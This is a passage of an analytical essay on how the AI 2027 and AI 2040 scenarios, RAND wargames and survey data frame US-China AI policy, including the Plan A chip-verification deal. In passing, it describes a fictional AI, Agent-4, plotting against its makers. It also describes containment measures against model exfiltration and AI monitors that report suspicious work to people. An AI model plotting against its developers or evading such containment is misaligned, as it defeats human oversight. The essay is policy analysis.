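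*AI 2027* includes both culprits. Chinese spies steal Agent-2, and Agent-4 plots against its makers. Readers who remember the theft as the main danger will probably want a different policy from those who remember Agent-4, even if both groups follow the plot correctly. The parallel with RAND's game is limited because its players were weighing different possible facts, and it is sensible to respond differently to a Chinese attack than to an accident that threatens China too. Their behaviour does not show that officials would change their minds if someone described the same facts differently.

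Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. In a real crisis, officials might have to act long before anyone could identify the attacker. Those who already see AI mainly as a contest with China might suspect China first and make cooperation impossible before better evidence arrived. Partly for this reason, the players suggested measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Like Aschenbrenner's security programme, these measures appeal to both supporters and opponents of racing.

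The four runs are modest evidence about officials. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those played in the same run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Smith and colleagues report what note-takers heard but don't count how many players favoured each policy. The designers also deliberately emphasised loss of control and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

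A second scenario, "Two Moonshots", is more relevant to racing. In it, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs in a companion report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential*.

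In this scenario, China has a state programme to reach AGI as soon as possible, which the public evidence does not show. Even so, the players did not all favour an American race. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

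The players also disagreed about whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to bypass the government's normal procedures and to seriously consider measures that could help American developers but make a crisis with China harder to control. Aschenbrenner and Fearon also disagree about whether a lead would be decisive. Players wanted the government to be able to assess such an advantage quickly and to check the technical claims behind both the Chinese timetable and the American company's announcement.

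This kind of game cannot separate the effect of the scenario from the opinions players bring to it. Predd and colleagues connect the players' recommendations with the players' views about China and safety, but the players may have held those views for years before the game. Much the same is probably true of readers of *Situational Awareness*.

### What an experiment on readers would need

To test the effect of framing, researchers could write three versions of a one-page forecast, all with the same dates, abilities and risks. One would introduce the forecast as a race with China, another as a danger to both countries, and the third as news about a commercial technology. The researchers would assign the versions to readers at random and ask everyone the same questions about spending, safety rules and a verified agreement with Beijing. Any consistent difference between the groups would come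 from the framing.

They would also need to ask for readers' opinions about China and AI beforehand. Otherwise they could not tell whether the race version persuades people who had no view or emboldens people who already wanted to race. The AI 2027 team chose a story partly to make the subject feel pressing, so they should also test a story and an argument that make the same claims, to see whether the story changes which policy readers prefer or only makes the claims more vivid.

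Testing security professionals this way would be difficult because there are few of them. Suppose 50% of people who read the commercial version favour more government spending on AI, compared with 60% of those who read the race version. Researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group, or about 1,200 for three versions, to detect that difference by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). They would need only about 40 in each group to detect a jump from 50% to 80%. An experiment on a few dozen officials could therefore detect a very large effect but would probably miss a moderate one.

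A survey of the public in several countries gives some idea of what such an experiment might find, though it did not test a race framing. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people who see AI as more risky prefer rules that favour safety over innovation, as do those who find its effects on society unpredictable or expect it to affect them personally. A text that made readers more afraid of AI itself might therefore increase support for caution. But the survey shows only a correlation, and people who already like regulation may also be quicker to call a technology dangerous.

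Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. International rules thus lacked clear support in the two countries that would have to agree on them. Both publics might still accept a deal, since a person can want national laws for chatbots and also want a treaty on superintelligence, and people with no clear preference may be open to persuasion. Across the survey, respondents who favoured international cooperation even if it meant giving up some national sovereignty were more likely to want international rules. An appeal to shared danger might work well with them but badly with people who put sovereignty first.

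Politicians already use the race framing as if it persuades people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes it as a political tool that limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements without force. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". His words show what he expected to persuade people, but not how many he persuaded or whether his allies would have opposed regulation anyway.

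### The deal in AI 2040

*AI 2040* begins in much the same world as *AI 2027*, with companies heading for an intelligence explosion that nobody controls. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and compares it with four other courses the American government might follow.

Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. Since neither government trusts the other, each must be able to detect cheating even if the other cheats as hard as it can. The deal relies on controlling advanced chips in three steps.

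First, the two governments take joint control of new chips. This is feasible because only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design them, and only a few factories, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. The factories are allowed to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check the deliveries.

Next, they find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators can trace many of the rest through the manufacturers' sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of the chips.

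Finally, the governments move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Monitoring equipment shows what kind of work the chips are doing. That equipment does not yet exist in usable form, and Alexander says it would take a year or two to develop. He has recommended grants to organizations that work on such technology.

Under the deal, existing companies continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. They also make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up with the leaders. The scenario calls part of the deal "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase that echoes nuclear deterrence.

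In the mid-2030s the two countries pause when AI reaches roughly the level of the most gifted humans. They use very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, inside guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out a model would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor the systems' work and report anything suspicious to people. The plan assumes that guards and monitoring can contain an AI as clever as a brilliant person, even if it is misaligned, but not a superintelligence.

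Alexander gives several reasons for not delaying longer. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, as New START between the United States and Russia did. The 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find could eventually support a secret project. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips to train a dangerous system, until no inspector could find them all.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Much of the plan depends on that figure. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips would have about one sixty-seventh of its former computing power. If algorithms improved roughly threefold each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the project would make up that loss in under four years. It could take much longer if secrecy and a lack of chips for experiments slowed its researchers, though the research that companies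 publish under the deal might help it.

In the scenario, the United States and China remain rivals in other ways. Alexander notes that if AI helped the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. China would then have reason to fear defeat even if nobody had broken the rules on AI. The two governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that both can monitor.

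Aschenbrenner expected China to accept American terms once it had no hope of winning. In *AI 2040*, China instead signs the agreement while it is behind but still in the race, because it prefers an enforced tie to a probable defeat. Its leaders also share some American worries about the speed of change and the danger of extinction. An American president has less reason to accept a tie, but in Alexander's summary, the US government does so after several alarming AI releases convince it that it has no control over events while the race continues.

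### Why the team gave advice this time

*AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, describes Plan A as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", the reverse of *AI 2027*'s disclaimer. The six do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they do predict that adopting it would have the consequences they describe.

AI 2040 gives its reasons for rejecting a race more directly than AI 2027 did. It argues that the winner is unlikely to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone for safety. It predicts that if the race continues, humans will lose effective control as AI becomes superintelligent. Even if a company aligned its AI, a tiny group or even one person could end up controlling the world's only superintelligences. AI 2040 also suggests that the heads of the leading companies understand these dangers and carry on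 because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. This passage is much harder for a hawk to read as support for racing than AI 2027's slowdown ending, because it counts an American victory with aligned AI as another danger.

AI 2040 keeps the scenario form because its team wanted to test their own advice. They think most proposals for AI policy fail when somebody tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed. An early version of their own proposal failed this way. It had the United States and China agree to a pause before AI could outperform human programmers, but the team realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this also changed their real policy priorities.

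This helps writers whether or not readers find a story more persuasive. A writer can make a recommendation to "verify compliance" without noticing that it depends on something not yet invented. That gap is harder to overlook in a story that follows the inspectors from month to month. But writers still choose what to examine. Alexander says that in this scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave believably and may try to thwart it. The team therefore put much more effort into explaining why China would sign than why an American president would ask.

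AI 2040 leaves a discussion of how to divide up the galaxies out of its main text, because the team feared that it would put off policymakers in Washington. Alexander's own post is openly patriotic. It appeared the week after the 250th anniversary of American independence, and in it he asks what would make the transition to AI one of the country's finest hours, alongside D-Day. He presents cooperation with China as an American achievement, which may appeal to readers who would distrust a plea on behalf of humanity.

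### How readers received the advice

The launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of". In a comment below it, one reader praised the detail but thought the political assumptions needed much more attention. The reader pointed out that by 2028, American leaders in the scenario believe in a race to superintelligence and see AI policy as inseparable from relations with China. The reader thought a typical presidential candidate would find superintelligence absurd and treat AI and China as separate subjects.

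The second half of this objection is doubtful, because American officials were connecting AI with China years before either scenario appeared. The first half is harder to answer. Vance had read *AI 2027* and still expected gradual change, and a leader who expects that would have little reason to offer China an equal share.

The commenter also asked why the American government in *AI 2040* never takes over the AI companies, even though it has the legal means and the companies are unpopular. The commenter argued that leaders who believe superintelligence is coming and is dangerous will not leave it in private hands, and that leaders who do not believe this have no reason for a deal. The first claim fits Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project. The second is too strong, because a government could want joint rules after a serious accident with less advanced AI. RAND's players wanted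 Chinese help against rogue agents that nobody had described as superintelligent.

The main complaint about how *AI 2027* treated China was that its plot made beating China look like the route to safety, whatever its writers intended. The commenter on *AI 2040* understood exactly what the team wanted but doubted that politicians would do it. The scenario's clear recommendation seems to have prevented a misunderstanding in this case, but one thoughtful comment on a sympathetic website is very weak evidence.

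The text states its policy openly, but a reader can still use the rest of it for another purpose. A hawk may accept the prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, decide that China would never allow inspections, and conclude that America has even less time to win. Another hawk may notice that the deal depends on American strength. China signs because it is losing, and in "Optimal China" a weaker country could not get a treaty. Both points could support tighter export controls and faster construction until the talks begin. The team would reply that a country cannot race safely up to a chosen date and then stop, but a reader who trusts American officials to judge the moment may not be convinced.

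Alexander reports that Kokotajlo sees Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes weakening safety rules to compete with China, voters should ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good. This aim is more modest than getting the plan adopted. It would succeed if supporters of racing had to describe what happens after America wins. Aschenbrenner did so only briefly, and the commissioners who proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI did not do so at all.

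Comparing the two scenarios cannot show how much the recommendation itself changed their reception, because almost everything except the writers is different. Four of the five people who wrote *AI 2027* are credited on *AI 2040*, and the fifth, Alexander, contributed some writing without taking credit as a co-author. But *AI 2040* has another plot, a longer timetable and far more optimistic claims, including a yearly dividend for Americans worth $25,000 each in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035, which could make a sceptic dismiss the treaty along with the economics. The American and Chinese governments were also moving towards talks, and the team had become better known, partly because Alexander and others credit *AI 2027* with foreseeing the spread of AI programming agents in early 2026. A fairer test would give two groups of readers *AI 2027* with its plot unchanged, add a page recommending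 a verified deal to one group's copies, and ask both groups what the President should do when China proposes a treaty.
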